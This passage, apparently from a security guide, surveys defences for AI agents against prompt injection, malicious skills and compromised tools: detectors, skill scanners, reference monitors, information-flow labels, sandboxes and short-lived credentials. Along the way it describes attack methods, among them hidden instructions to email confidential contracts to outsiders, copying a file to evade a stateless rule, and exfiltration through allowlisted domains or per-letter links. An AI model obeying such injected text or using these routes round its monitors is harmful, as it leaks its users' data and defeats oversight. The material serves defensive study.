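In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences. These included defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its own rules. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had used fixed attacks or weak methods of improving them.

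Nasr and colleagues instead repeatedly proposed attacks, measured how well they worked and revised them. They used four methods. One calculated changes from the model's internal workings, one trained a language model to write better attacks, and one had a language model rewrite the most promising attempts. The fourth was a contest with more than 500 people. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

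Four of the defences were stand-alone detectors. The rewriting method succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them (Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. On a selected group of tests across several defences, the method broke 69% of the scenarios, while the human participants together broke all of them.

These attackers had plenty of computing power and could see each detector's confidence score after every attempt, advantages that a stranger emailing the company's assistant would lack. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could be made to fail, not how much effort that would take. They acknowledge that detectors are easy to install and still stop some unsophisticated attacks.

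In a 2026 follow-up, *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues tested ten defences against an attacker who made only a few attempts and learned only whether an injection had worked. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. That is far below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues reported. The attacker's more limited information may explain part of the difference, but the two tests also used different models and tasks.

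The attacks in *AutoDojo* worked much better when the user left the choice of action open. If the user says "do what this email asks", almost any instruction in the email could be part of the job, so the agent is more exposed than if the user says "send this customer the September invoice". Ma and colleagues also found that some defences that limit an agent's actions still worked against the adaptive attacks.

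*BrowseSafe++* (2026) drew 32,187 of its 38,675 pairs of web pages from injections found on live websites. When the researchers revised the injections using feedback from the agent under attack, their average success rate was 78.79%. Some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one but obeyed the same injection while carrying out a task. This supports checking text separately before the agent reads it, even if the checker and the agent use the same model.

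### Skill scanners

Several security companies now offer scanners that check skills before users install them. In June 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits tested Cisco's scanner and the scanners at two public marketplaces, ClawHub and skills.sh. Its report, *The sorry state of skill distribution*, found that malicious skills got past all of them. The firm built four such skills. Three took less than an hour to devise and write, and the fourth took a few hours.

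Trail of Bits blames how scanning works more than any particular bug. An attacker can run a scanner as often as necessary before publishing a skill. Language models are expensive to run on every file, so scanners use weaker models or skip some material. A scanner also cannot determine where a skill will run. Uploading log files to a server is routine if the company owns it but theft if an attacker does.

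A legitimate skill can look as suspicious as a malicious one. Anthropic's official skills for office documents include a script that makes another program load extra code. Trail of Bits found it hard to imagine anything more suspicious in a skill, although the script appears to serve a legitimate purpose. Cisco's scanner rated it a low to medium risk, partly because its language model treated the explanation written in the skill as valid. An attacker can also write a convincing explanation, so a scanner that relies on these explanations will let more malicious skills through, while one that ignores them will flag more legitimate skills.

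Better scanners can close individual gaps. Trail of Bits submitted improvements to Cisco's scanner, and *The Devil Wears Markdown*, from November, lists inspecting compiled code among its methods, something the earlier version had failed to do. But an attacker can test against the improved scanner too. Trail of Bits recommends curated collections of skills instead, and maintains one.

Four skills show that the scanners can fail but don't establish how often, which was hard to measure until recently. *Context Matters* (March 2026) treated scanner results only as alerts because no reliable collection of known malicious skills existed, and noted that scanners could disagree because their assumptions differed. Guo and colleagues have since assembled 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular harmless ones. The strongest scanner built for skills caught 98.4% of the skills that relied on malicious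 code, but did far worse with harmful instructions written in ordinary language. Tools built for other purposes did badly on skills, and one flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless ones.

### Repeated and careless attacks

Detectors look more useful against the attacks that people commonly publish. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from public marketplaces, 81% of which came from two accounts. VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files against many malware scanners, ranked near the bottom on the full collection but at the top on these 703. Its detection rate differed by 66 percentage points depending on which skills the researchers counted.

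Guo and colleagues conclude that tests based only on published attacks are misleading, which is true if the aim is to predict how a scanner will handle new attacks. But a company that installs skills from a public marketplace will encounter common attacks most often. Even so, the 703 skills probably make VirusTotal look better than it is, because the researchers found many of them by starting from public reports of malicious skills, and attacks already reported are the most likely to have signatures.

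Other researchers have seen the same repetition. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* describes attackers uploading many malicious skills at once and republishing the same skill under new names. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found that many flagged skills were undisguised and used words such as "stealer" in their text. Only 82 of the skills it found concealed a harmful purpose behind a useful one. Staff can use a single signature to remove every identical copy of a skill with almost no effort, which leaves them more time to look for skills that are disguised.

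Detectors can also make adaptive attacks harder. An attacker who has to send twenty emails to find one that works gives the company up to nineteen chances to notice. This helps only if somebody looks at the alerts, which is unlikely if a thousand false ones arrive every day.

### Why anomaly detection is hard to deploy

Anomaly detection can detect a new attack by its effects, as Koi says it did with the malicious mail tool. But organisations have been slow to adopt it despite decades of research.

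In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why machine learning was so rarely used to find attacks on real networks when it worked well elsewhere. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has examples only of normal activity and must treat everything else as suspect. Normal network traffic also varies enormously. Mistakes do more harm than in product recommendation, since each false alarm takes an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. Unusual activity may also be harmless, so when an alarm shows that a computer sent more data than usual, an analyst still has to find out why.

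The company assistant would cause all of these problems. It might write to a new customer, send hundreds of messages at the end of a quarter or work differently after an update to its language model. It can also make different tool calls for the same request on different days. It is probably harder to predict than most conventional software.

Some parts of the system behave much more regularly. The document converter, for example, has little reason to contact the internet. A detector could raise few false alarms using a short description of the converter's normal behaviour, which would be close to a policy if written in advance.

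Anomaly detection can also limit damage even when it doesn't catch the attacker. Cohen observed in 1984 that a virus could stay below an alarm threshold if its author knew the threshold, but that this would slow its spread. Similarly, a mail tool that copied one message in a hundred would be harder to notice than one that copied everything, but it would steal far less.

### The three test cases

Each kind of detector has some chance of catching each attack on the company assistant, but under different conditions.

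| Test case | Signature | Classifier or language-model judge | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious update | Catches it once somebody publishes the package name, hash or domain | May spot the added line if it can read the new code | May notice that every message now goes to a second address |
| Malicious message | Catches it if the attacker reuses recorded wording | May recognise it if it resembles earlier injections | May notice a contract going to a stranger |
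| Unknown flaw | Misses a new exploit, but may catch a known tool that the attacker runs afterwards | A malware classifier may recognise a similar file, but a prompt-injection detector is unlikely to help | May notice the converter starting another program or contacting the internet |

To detect the malicious update, a judge needs to read the code. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that 3,007 of the 18,770 active servers in the official MCP registry, or 16.0%, ran remotely and offered neither a package nor a link to their source code. An anomaly detector could still work with such a server if it could see the mail the server sends, but the company usually cannot see that traffic. Even on the company's own machines, the detector would have learned that copying every message was normal if the company first installed the mail tool after 17 September.

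Zhang and colleagues note that injections often consist of harmless-looking language that becomes malicious only in the context of the agent's task. For example, "Please send the signed contract to this address" could be a legitimate request from a customer. A judge that knows what the user asked for has more information, and the two judges in Liu's test caught between 54% and 78% of the injections in agents' data at a 1% false-positive rate. An anomaly detector might flag an attacker's address because it is unfamiliar, but it would also flag a new customer's. If the detector only sends an alert, the agent will have sent the contract before anybody reads the alert.

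Anomaly detection is most likely to work against the unknown flaw, because the converter's normal behaviour is so simple. Freund found the xz backdoor in a similar way, by noticing unusually slow logins. But malicious code in the converter could read the repository credential within seconds. Unless the detector can stop the program immediately, somebody will have to revoke the credential and find out what the attacker did with it.

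## Enforcing a policy before each action

Policy enforcement checks each action before it runs, so unlike an alert alone, it can stop the assistant from leaking the contract. Its effectiveness depends on how much of the assistant's behaviour the checks cover, and the checks also block some legitimate work.

### Reference monitors

James Anderson described the reference monitor, the component that makes these checks, in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. It must check every action, be impossible for attackers to tamper with, and be small enough for people to verify that it works. The lecture slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* describe the first requirement as getting control "on every policy-relevant event".

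The obvious place for the company assistant's monitor is between the language model and the tools, because every tool call already passes through the harness there. The monitor can be a short program that compares each tool's name and arguments with a list of rules. The language model cannot serve as its own monitor because it is far too large and unpredictable to verify, and the attacker can influence it through the text it reads.

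In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) compared a monitor that enforces rules outside the model with a prompt that told the agent not to leak data. They asked an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini to summarise an outside document containing hidden instructions. With only the prompt, the agent emailed top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With the monitor, it leaked nothing in five trials under each of three configurations, and it still sent a legitimate internal summary every time. The sample is small and covers only one model, but it shows how unreliable an instruction can be.

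Two more principles come from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Least privilege means giving a program only the powers its job requires. Default denial means blocking any action that no rule allows. The slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* describe this as basing decisions "on permission rather than exclusion". If the company lists only what the assistant must not do, every attack it fails to think of gets through, whereas forgetting something on a list of permitted actions blocks a legitimate task, and an employee will probably complain.

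A monitor needs no record of attacks mainly because it denies actions by default. It only compares the proposed action with the permitted ones, so its decision is the same whether the model obeyed a hidden instruction, misread the request or made some other mistake.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a single execution of a program and stop it if the next step, given what has happened so far, would break a policy. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule that something bad never happens, where each violation occurs at a definite moment and no later step can undo it.

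"Never send a contract to an outsider" is a safety property because the assistant breaks the rule at the moment it sends the contract. "Answer every customer eventually" is not a safety property because, however long the assistant has ignored a customer, it could still reply later. A monitor can therefore never establish that the assistant has broken this rule. If the monitor stopped the assistant anyway, it would also stop runs in which the assistant was about to reply.

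A monitor also cannot enforce every safety property. A violation of "Answer every customer within two days" happens at a definite moment, but a monitor can neither stop time nor write the reply. Basin, Jugé and colleagues refined Schneider's result in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

Information flow, meaning what an outsider can learn from a system's behaviour, falls outside the class for a different reason. Suppose the assistant refreshes a supplier's public price list only when a confidential contract is worth more than £1 million. The supplier can see the visit in its web server's logs and work out that the contract is large. Nothing in that execution looks wrong, because the assistant only visited a public page. Detecting the leak requires comparing this execution with the one that would have happened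 if the contract had been smaller, which a monitor watching one execution cannot do.

Information-flow control therefore uses labels as an approximation. The system labels data by source or secrecy, carries the labels along as it copies and combines the data, and checks them before any data leaves. The rule "Never send data with a confidential label to an outsider" is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it.

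The approximation misses some leaks and also blocks harmless actions. It misses the visit to the price list because the request contains no confidential data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) accept this limitation in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, where they prove that their labels stop direct flows of data but not leaks through the agent's choice of actions. Stopping those leaks too would essentially mean banning every publicly visible tool call after the agent had used a tool that might read a secret. Labels also block too much because nobody can tell exactly which parts of its input a language model used. After the assistant has read a contract, a cautious system labels everything the model writes as confidential, even "Thank you for your email."

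### Blocking the malicious message

With labels and a monitor in place, the malicious message would fail as follows:

1. An employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The harness labels this request trusted.
2. The assistant reads the mailbox. The harness labels the emails untrusted, because anyone can write to the company. From then on, it assumes that untrusted text may have influenced whatever the model proposes.
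3. One email tells the assistant to send a customer's contract to a stranger. The model obeys and opens the file, which the harness labels confidential.
4. The model writes a tool call that would send the contract to the stranger.
5. The harness holds the call while the monitor evaluates the rule for sending mail.
6. The monitor blocks the call and returns an error. The model can still finish the summary.

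The rule could look like this:

```
before send_mail(recipient, text, attachment):
    if recipient is outside the company
       and untrusted text may have influenced this call
       and the text or attachment is confidential:
        block
    if recipient is an employee or a listed customer:
        allow
    otherwise:
        block
```

The last line denies anything the policy doesn't allow, so it would have stopped this message even without labels, because the stranger is not a listed customer. The labels matter when the attacker is a listed customer. For example, if a customer's email tells the assistant to send them a competitor's contract, a list of permitted addresses would allow the message, but the label would block it.

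The same rule blocks an honest customer who asks for a copy of her own contract, because her email is untrusted too. Costa and colleagues use more precise labels that name the people who may read each document. If the staff and customer A may read one contract, and the staff and customer B another, only the staff may read a text that draws on both. A rule that every recipient must be a permitted reader would let customer A receive her own contract. A hidden instruction could still make the assistant send that contract, but only to people entitled to see it.

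### Attacks in more than one step

A rule that looks at each action separately can miss an attack spread over several. Suppose the company writes this rule:

```
before send_mail(recipient, attachment):
    if attachment is in the contracts folder
       and recipient is outside the company:
        block
```

The malicious message could tell the assistant to copy the contract to a file called agenda.pdf in another folder and then send the copy. No rule forbids copying, and agenda.pdf is not in the contracts folder, so the monitor allows both steps.

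This rule is stateless, meaning that it keeps no information from one action to the next. A stateful version remembers where the contents of each file came from:

```
at the start:
    label every file in the contracts folder confidential

after copy(source, destination):
    give destination the label of source

before send_mail(recipient, attachment):
    if attachment is labelled confidential
       and recipient is outside the company:
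        block
```

Now agenda.pdf becomes confidential when the assistant copies the contract into it, and the monitor blocks the email. The label follows every copy, so the monitor would still block the email after ten copies in a row. A minute earlier, the assistant could have sent an ordinary agenda.pdf with the same tool call, so any stateless rule about that call would be wrong in one of the two cases.

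Instead of copying the contract, the model might read it and type its contents into a new file. A stateful monitor therefore also has to track what the model has read and label what it writes accordingly.

### Permissions for each task

The system in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the name and arguments of each tool call. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under stated conditions, such as when the call names a particular recipient. Rules that forbid take priority, and the system blocks any call that no rule covers.

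The right permissions depend on the task, and writing new rules by hand for every request would be tedious. Progent therefore has a language model write them from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside data. Suppose the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The initial policy permits only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize recent mail and post the summary on Slack, a messaging service, so the agent now needs permission to read mail and post messages. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

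The language model that revises the policy could follow that instruction and add permission to send mail. To prevent this, Progent uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions, to check whether the revised policy would permit any call that the old one did not. If it would, a person has to approve the change, so an attacker cannot widen the agent's permissions unnoticed. Otherwise the change takes effect automatically.

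On AgentDojo, with agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another prompt-injection benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. But these tests simulated a careless user by automatically approving every expansion of the policy. The 1.0% therefore depends partly on how well the policy-writing model resisted hidden instructions, and does not test the guarantee. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to check.

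Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the agent's permissions. For example, a web page might persuade the agent to choose the attacker's product from several that the user would accept, all of which the agent is permitted to buy. Progent also does not check the agent's written answers, so a hidden instruction could still make a summary misleading.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

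CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) and FIDES (Costa and colleagues, 2025) change the agent itself. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that both keep untrusted data away from the model that plans the actions, an idea Simon Willison proposed in 2023. CaMeL works out the sequence of actions from the user's request, so text the agent reads later cannot change that sequence.

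FIDES puts untrusted results into named variables. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of the latest three emails. The planner calls the mail tool and gets back only the name of a variable holding the emails. It passes that name to a second model, which has no tools, to summarize them. The summary goes into another variable, and the planner sends its contents to the colleague. A hidden instruction in an email might make the second model write a false or empty summary, but it cannot change the recipient.

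The planner sometimes needs information from the emails, such as whether one of them asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no. An attacker can still make the answer wrong, but a yes or no cannot contain an instruction to send a contract. The monitor checks the labels before each tool call. It allows actions with serious consequences only if untrusted text has not influenced the decision to take them, and it lets the agent send data only to permitted readers.

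Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 when FIDES hid untrusted text without enforcing any rules, and none when it also enforced the rules. But task completion without attacks, averaged over the benchmark's four areas, fell from 84% to 50%. Many banking tasks failed because they required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. Other tasks failed because the model handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model than GPT-4o, completion of travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

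The perfect security score is partly due to how the researchers chose the labels. They treated a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This made the comparison clear, but a company does not know in advance where attackers will hide their instructions. It would have to label data by source, such as by treating all incoming mail as untrusted, which would probably block more legitimate work.

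### Rules about what led to an action

Palumbo and colleagues' system, FORGE, records messages, tool calls and results as a graph and links each event to any later event it may have influenced. Before an action runs, FORGE follows the links backwards and applies its rules to the events it finds. Its rule against leaks has the same three conditions as the first part of the mail rule above: an external recipient, untrusted influence and confidential data.

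The graph also supports rules about the order of events. In one case study, FORGE stopped a coding assistant from publishing its code until security scans had covered every recent edit. In another, a group of agents had to get a supervisor's approval before looking up drug information. Without enforcement, they made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 trials. When FORGE blocked such requests and gave the reason, the agents asked for approval and reached the right answer in every trial.

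Palumbo and colleagues ran two policies in the same system on AgentDojo. One applied FIDES's rules, and the other checked whether the user had requested an action's effect and whether the action's destination came from an acceptable source. The second policy could therefore allow an action even after the agent had read untrusted text. All three versions of the GPT-4o agent in the table also used AgentDojo's simple defence of repeating the user's request after each batch of tool results.

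| Enforcement | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| FIDES's rules | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE's own policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |

FORGE's own policy preserved nearly twice as many tasks as the FIDES policy, at about the same level of security. The comparison is probably unfair to FIDES as a complete system, because the test used AgentDojo's standard agent, which does not hide untrusted text from its planner. Even so, a rule about the particular action and its destination seems to preserve many more tasks than one that blocks every serious action once the agent has read something untrusted.

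Enforcing a policy can also help agents complete more tasks. Palumbo and colleagues turned the written policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop into rules and tested three leading models. With the rules enforced, the share of tasks completed rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. The tasks required following the company's policies, so a block with an explanation gave the agent a chance to correct a mistake. The median check took less than a millisecond.

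These results depend on FORGE detecting every relevant action and correctly recording what influenced it. An agent that opened a raw network connection instead of using a function FORGE monitors would avoid the check.

### Policies built from examples

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces each proposed tool call to a fixed set of facts, such as whether the task permits that tool and where each argument came from. Software works out some of these facts directly, and a language model supplies others by choosing from a short list of answers. Fixed rules then determine whether the call is allowed.

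A language model drafted the rules in advance from tool descriptions, harmless tasks and records of earlier attacks. A solver then looked for any combination of facts that the draft would allow despite breaking a stated security requirement. After ten rounds of revision with human review, the researchers froze the rules and tested them on cases they had set aside.

Zhang and colleagues used AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which agents often have to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. The table shows the results with DeepSeek-v4-pro, a 2026 model. They adapted CaMeL to fit their tests, so its figures may understate how well the original performs.

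| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 87.8% | 8.6% | 76.7% |
| Progent | 0.8% | 81.6% | 1.4% | 21.7% |
| CaMeL, adapted | 0.0% | 20.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ActGov | 0.0% | 75.5% | 0.7% | 60.0% |

On AgentDojo, Progent let the agent complete more tasks than ActGov did and stopped nearly as many attacks. On AgentDyn, the agent failed most of the tasks with Progent and all of them with CaMeL. CaMeL's result makes sense because an agent that commits to a plan before reading anything cannot follow instructions it finds while carrying out that plan.

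ActGov's advantage on AgentDyn depends on preparing rules for that benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues applied the rules they had built for AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of the tasks. The reverse swap cut completion on AgentDojo to 22.4%. Default denial kept the agent safe in these swaps mainly by stopping it from working. The preparation also used known attacks, so ActGov depends more on attack records than a rule about permitted addresses does. The researchers split pairs of tasks and attacks between preparation and testing, so some attacks may have appeared in both sets, paired with different tasks.

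Few of the attacks on this newer model succeeded even without a defence, but benchmark attacks are weaker than those from an attacker who adapts to the target. Rewording an attack should make no difference to a rule that only compares a recipient with a list, but it could cause ActGov to make the wrong decision if it misleads the model that identifies where an argument came from, because ActGov applies its fixed rules to that model's output.

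### When the call is harmless and the effect is not

Monitors that check tool calls would all miss a malicious update that makes a mail tool add a second recipient after the call. A better rule about the call would not help, because the call is identical to the one an uncompromised tool would receive. These monitors rely on each tool doing what its description says.

The same problem arises with legitimate tools. A coding agent may ask to run a script using a tool call that contains only the script's name. The script could read a password file and send it to an outside server. The monitor can't tell what the script will do from the command's text alone, but if it lets the script run to find out, the passwords may be sent before the monitor can stop it.

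Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, deal with this by running each command provisionally. Their system, which Google researchers and academics built for agents that use a command line, works in five steps:

1. Tether runs the command on a temporary layer over the file system, so its changes do not reach the real files.
2. It records the command's system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system to open a file, for example, or connect to a network.
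3. A proxy on the same machine holds each outgoing network request.
4. Tether translates what it has recorded into simple actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and updates the label of each file.
5. If the policy permits the actions so far, the proxy releases the request. At the end, Tether makes the file changes permanent or discards them.

The monitor can therefore check many of a command's effects before they reach the outside world. Its rules are stateful, so Tether would also catch an agent that copied a contract to a new file before uploading it. When Tether cannot trace how data moved, it defaults to the worst case, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, it treats the second as a copy of the first.

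Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Tether blocked all 344 in-scope attacks. It wrongly interrupted 2.3% of the harmless runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 5.0% on LinuxArena, or 4.7% overall. For comparison, the researchers tested the language-model judge that Claude Code uses to review commands. With its standard rules, the judge caught 91.6% of the same attacks and interrupted 9.7% of the harmless runs. When given Tether's policy in writing, it caught 89.2% of the attacks and interrupted 3.5% of the harmless runs. It missed attacks hidden inside scripts, where the command did not show what the attack would do.

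"In-scope" leaves out a great deal:

- Runs with programs that continue in the background, because Tether's recording stops when the main command ends.
- Runs that query databases, because Tether does not track data inside them.
- Attacks that lie entirely in the meaning of permitted work, such as adding malicious code to a file the agent is supposed to edit.
- Runs that the researchers could not replay, for example because they could not imitate an outside service.

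Among the replayable runs, 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena required a person or system to understand the content. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involved background programs or databases. Tether could stop these runs with a stricter policy that blocks background programs and databases altogether, but many legitimate tasks need a database. If these percentages all refer to the same total, the perfect score covers about a third of the replayable runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and only about 6% on LinuxArena.

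The true false-alarm rate may also be higher than reported, because Sistla and colleagues refined the policy by testing it on runs from the benchmarks. Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether interrupted, 50 involved changes to protected system files that the task had not mentioned, sometimes as part of installing software. In another 17, the agent opened secret files while searching a whole folder, and Tether could not detect whether it had used their contents.

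Tether falls well short of Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small. The researchers used Lean, a proof-checking language, to prove that their 24 rules have properties such as never letting secret data leave the machine. But those proofs assume that Tether translates system calls correctly, and it also relies on the operating system's kernel, the recording software and the proxy. An AI agent that the researchers set to attack an early version succeeded in 40% of attempts, partly because Tether failed to track hard links, which give one file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, the agent never succeeded in a test with ten tasks, but a monitor can still have unknown flaws, like any other program.

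How much Tether's approach would help with the malicious update depends on how the mail tool steals the mail. If the tool opens a separate connection to the attacker's server, the proxy can hold the request, and a rule listing permitted servers will block it. If the tool instead adds a hidden recipient and passes the message to the usual mail provider, the connection looks normal. Tether's rules for network traffic deal with files and servers, not with the recipients inside a message. The company would need a further rule:

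```
before an email leaves the machine:
    if its recipients differ from those in the approved tool call:
        block
```

The monitor has to read the outgoing message to apply this rule. Tether can currently decrypt web traffic only for the imitation services in its tests, though Sistla and colleagues say that a different proxy could extend this to other services. The mail tool may also run continuously as a separate program, which Tether does not yet track. If the tool runs on its provider's computers, the company cannot record what it does, and the copy leaves from a machine that the company's monitor does not control.

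Monitoring effects should help more with the unknown flaw, because the document converter runs on the company's own machine and its job is simple. A monitor that checks only tool calls detects, at most, a request to convert an attachment. One that works like Tether could detect the converter reading the repository credential and trying to contact an outside server. If the company has labelled the credential secret, the monitor can block the connection without any prior record of the bug. An attacker who can also take over the operating system's kernel could disable the monitor first.

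## Isolation and limited credentials

An attacker who gets past a monitor can do only as much harm as the agent's machine, network connection and credentials allow. A company can limit all three in advance without knowing how the attack will work.

OpenAI uses the term "effective blast radius" for the harm that remains possible after every control has taken effect. It also suggests working out the most serious thing an agent can finish before someone else has to decide. If the company assistant can open any contract and send mail without approval, it can leak every contract. Limiting it to saving drafts means an employee has to send them, but the assistant might still have another way to leak the contracts it has read.

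### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, other programs and connections a program can reach. As OpenAI points out, a harness does not automatically provide one, so an agent on an employee's laptop may be able to open anything the employee can.

The lightest way to isolate the document converter is to run it as an ordinary process with few permissions. The operating system gives it a separate account and blocks it from opening other files or contacting the internet. A container also gives the converter its own view of the file system and network, but all the containers on a machine normally share one kernel, the core of the operating system. A kernel flaw can therefore let an attacker escape from either a restricted process or a container. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still needs a flaw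 in the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the host computer.

The company also has to decide what to put inside. Suppose it runs the whole assistant in one virtual machine, with the converter, the mail tool and the repository credential. An attacker who exploits the converter can read the credential without ever leaving the sandbox, which protects the company's other machines but nothing that the assistant holds. It would be safer to isolate the converter by itself:

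1. For each attachment, the harness starts a new virtual machine containing only the converter and that file, with no credentials and no network connection.
2. The converter turns the file into text.
3. The harness copies out the text and destroys the virtual machine.

The attacker now controls a machine that holds only the file they sent. They can still choose the text it outputs, which could include a hidden instruction to the assistant. Exploiting the unknown flaw then amounts to sending a malicious message, so the harness must treat the converter's output as untrusted, just like the original email.

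The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA and four other agencies, recommends isolating high-risk agents and giving agents no write access to their logs. In one example, an attacker compromises a scheduling component used by a customer-support agent. Poor separation lets the attacker move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

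A sandbox does little against the malicious message itself, because the assistant can still send the contract through the mail tool it has permission to use.

### Listed network destinations

The company can send all of the assistant's traffic through a firewall or proxy that allows connections only to listed destinations, such as the mail provider and the code repository. This stops malicious code from contacting the attacker's server, even if nobody has reported that server. The list has to cover address lookups too, because the attack on Claude Code leaked keys through the lookup that ping performs.

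This would not stop the malicious update if the mail tool adds a hidden recipient and passes the message to the usual mail provider, because the provider is on the list. The provider delivers the attacker's copy from its own computers, so the company's machine never connects to the attacker. Koi later published the domain that received the stolen mail, but blocking it at the company's firewall would not have stopped copies sent this way. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, which here means at the provider. If the provider can restrict the company's account to approved recipients, it can refuse the hidden copy.

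OpenAI also advises companies to block any new action that a tool gains in an update until somebody reviews it. That is sensible, but the malicious mail tool did not need a new action because it could already send mail before the update.

A listed destination is also unsafe if an attacker can read what arrives there. Willison, a software developer who tracks attacks on agents, describes several cases. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's own servers, so researchers at PromptArmor made Cowork upload files there using an attacker's account. Google's Antigravity permitted a site where anyone can create a page that records incoming requests. Salesforce's list included an expired domain, which researchers registered.

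An agent that is barred from making up web addresses may still be able to leak data. Claude's web tool could open only addresses that came from the user, a search or a page it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links, which recorded the name in the site's logs. Anthropic prevented this by stopping the tool from following links inside fetched pages.

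Limiting the assistant to a short list of destinations is still worthwhile because it blocks the easiest routes. But the company also needs to know which accounts the assistant can use at each destination and who can read them.

### Narrow, short-lived credentials

The damage an attacker can do with a stolen credential depends on which systems accept it, what it allows there and how long it works. Suppose an attacker exploits the document converter, which runs on the same machine as the rest of the assistant. The table compares two credentials the attacker might find.

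| | Write access to every repository, with no expiry date | Read access to one repository, for one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Copy code | Everything | One repository |
| Insert malicious code | Yes, unless another control blocks it | No |
| Delete code | Yes, unless another control blocks it | No |
| Time available | Until somebody revokes the credential | Up to an hour |
| Work after the theft | Check every repository for changes | Assume that outsiders have the code from one repository |

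If the company took 14 days to notice, the same as Mandiant's median dwell time, the attacker could use the broad credential for 336 hours. The narrow one would expire within the first hour, and its scope would prevent the attacker from changing or deleting code. An hour is still long enough to copy a repository, though, and the code may contain other passwords.

Even the narrow credential may allow more than the assistant needs for its original task, finding out when a bug will be fixed. The assistant could do that with permission to read bug reports and no access to the code.

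Short lifetimes help only if the attacker cannot keep renewing the credential. OpenAI describes a way to tie each credential to a task:

1. An employee's request creates a task token, which identifies the employee, the agent and the permitted purpose.
2. The harness exchanges the token for a short-lived credential that works for one resource and one type of action.
3. The repository checks the credential before each request.
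4. The credential expires, and the agent needs a valid task to get another.

An attacker who controls the harness could keep requesting credentials until the task ends, so the service that issues them should run on a separate machine and end the task when the work is done. The service could also make approved repository requests on the assistant's behalf instead of giving it the repository credential. The attacker could then misuse the connection while they had access to the harness's machine, but could not steal the credential.

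The Australian Cyber Security Centre likewise recommends credentials that expire when the job ends, with new ones issued for high-impact actions only when needed. It warns against relying on a permission check made only at startup. Willison advises giving coding agents credentials only for test accounts with strict spending limits, so a thief cannot reach the live product or run up a large bill.

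A narrow credential can still allow harm within its scope. The mail tool needs permission to send mail, and after the malicious update it can use that permission alone to steal the mail it handles. Separate credentials at least keep the tool from reaching the company's code.

Stopping the assistant after an attack may not be enough. OpenAI notes that ending a task may leave a credential valid at another service, while revoking the credential does not stop work already in progress. A company needs to be able to do both.

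### Reversible and delayed actions

The company can limit the damage from some attacks by making the assistant's changes reversible. The repository can keep earlier versions of the code, and the database can keep deleted records for 30 days. This works only if somebody notices the attack in time and the assistant's credentials don't also let it erase the backups.

OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that is allowed to propose a repair to a private repository but not to merge it into the main code. A hidden instruction tells the agent to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. The agent might waste time or propose a harmful change, but the repository's rules stop that change from reaching customers.

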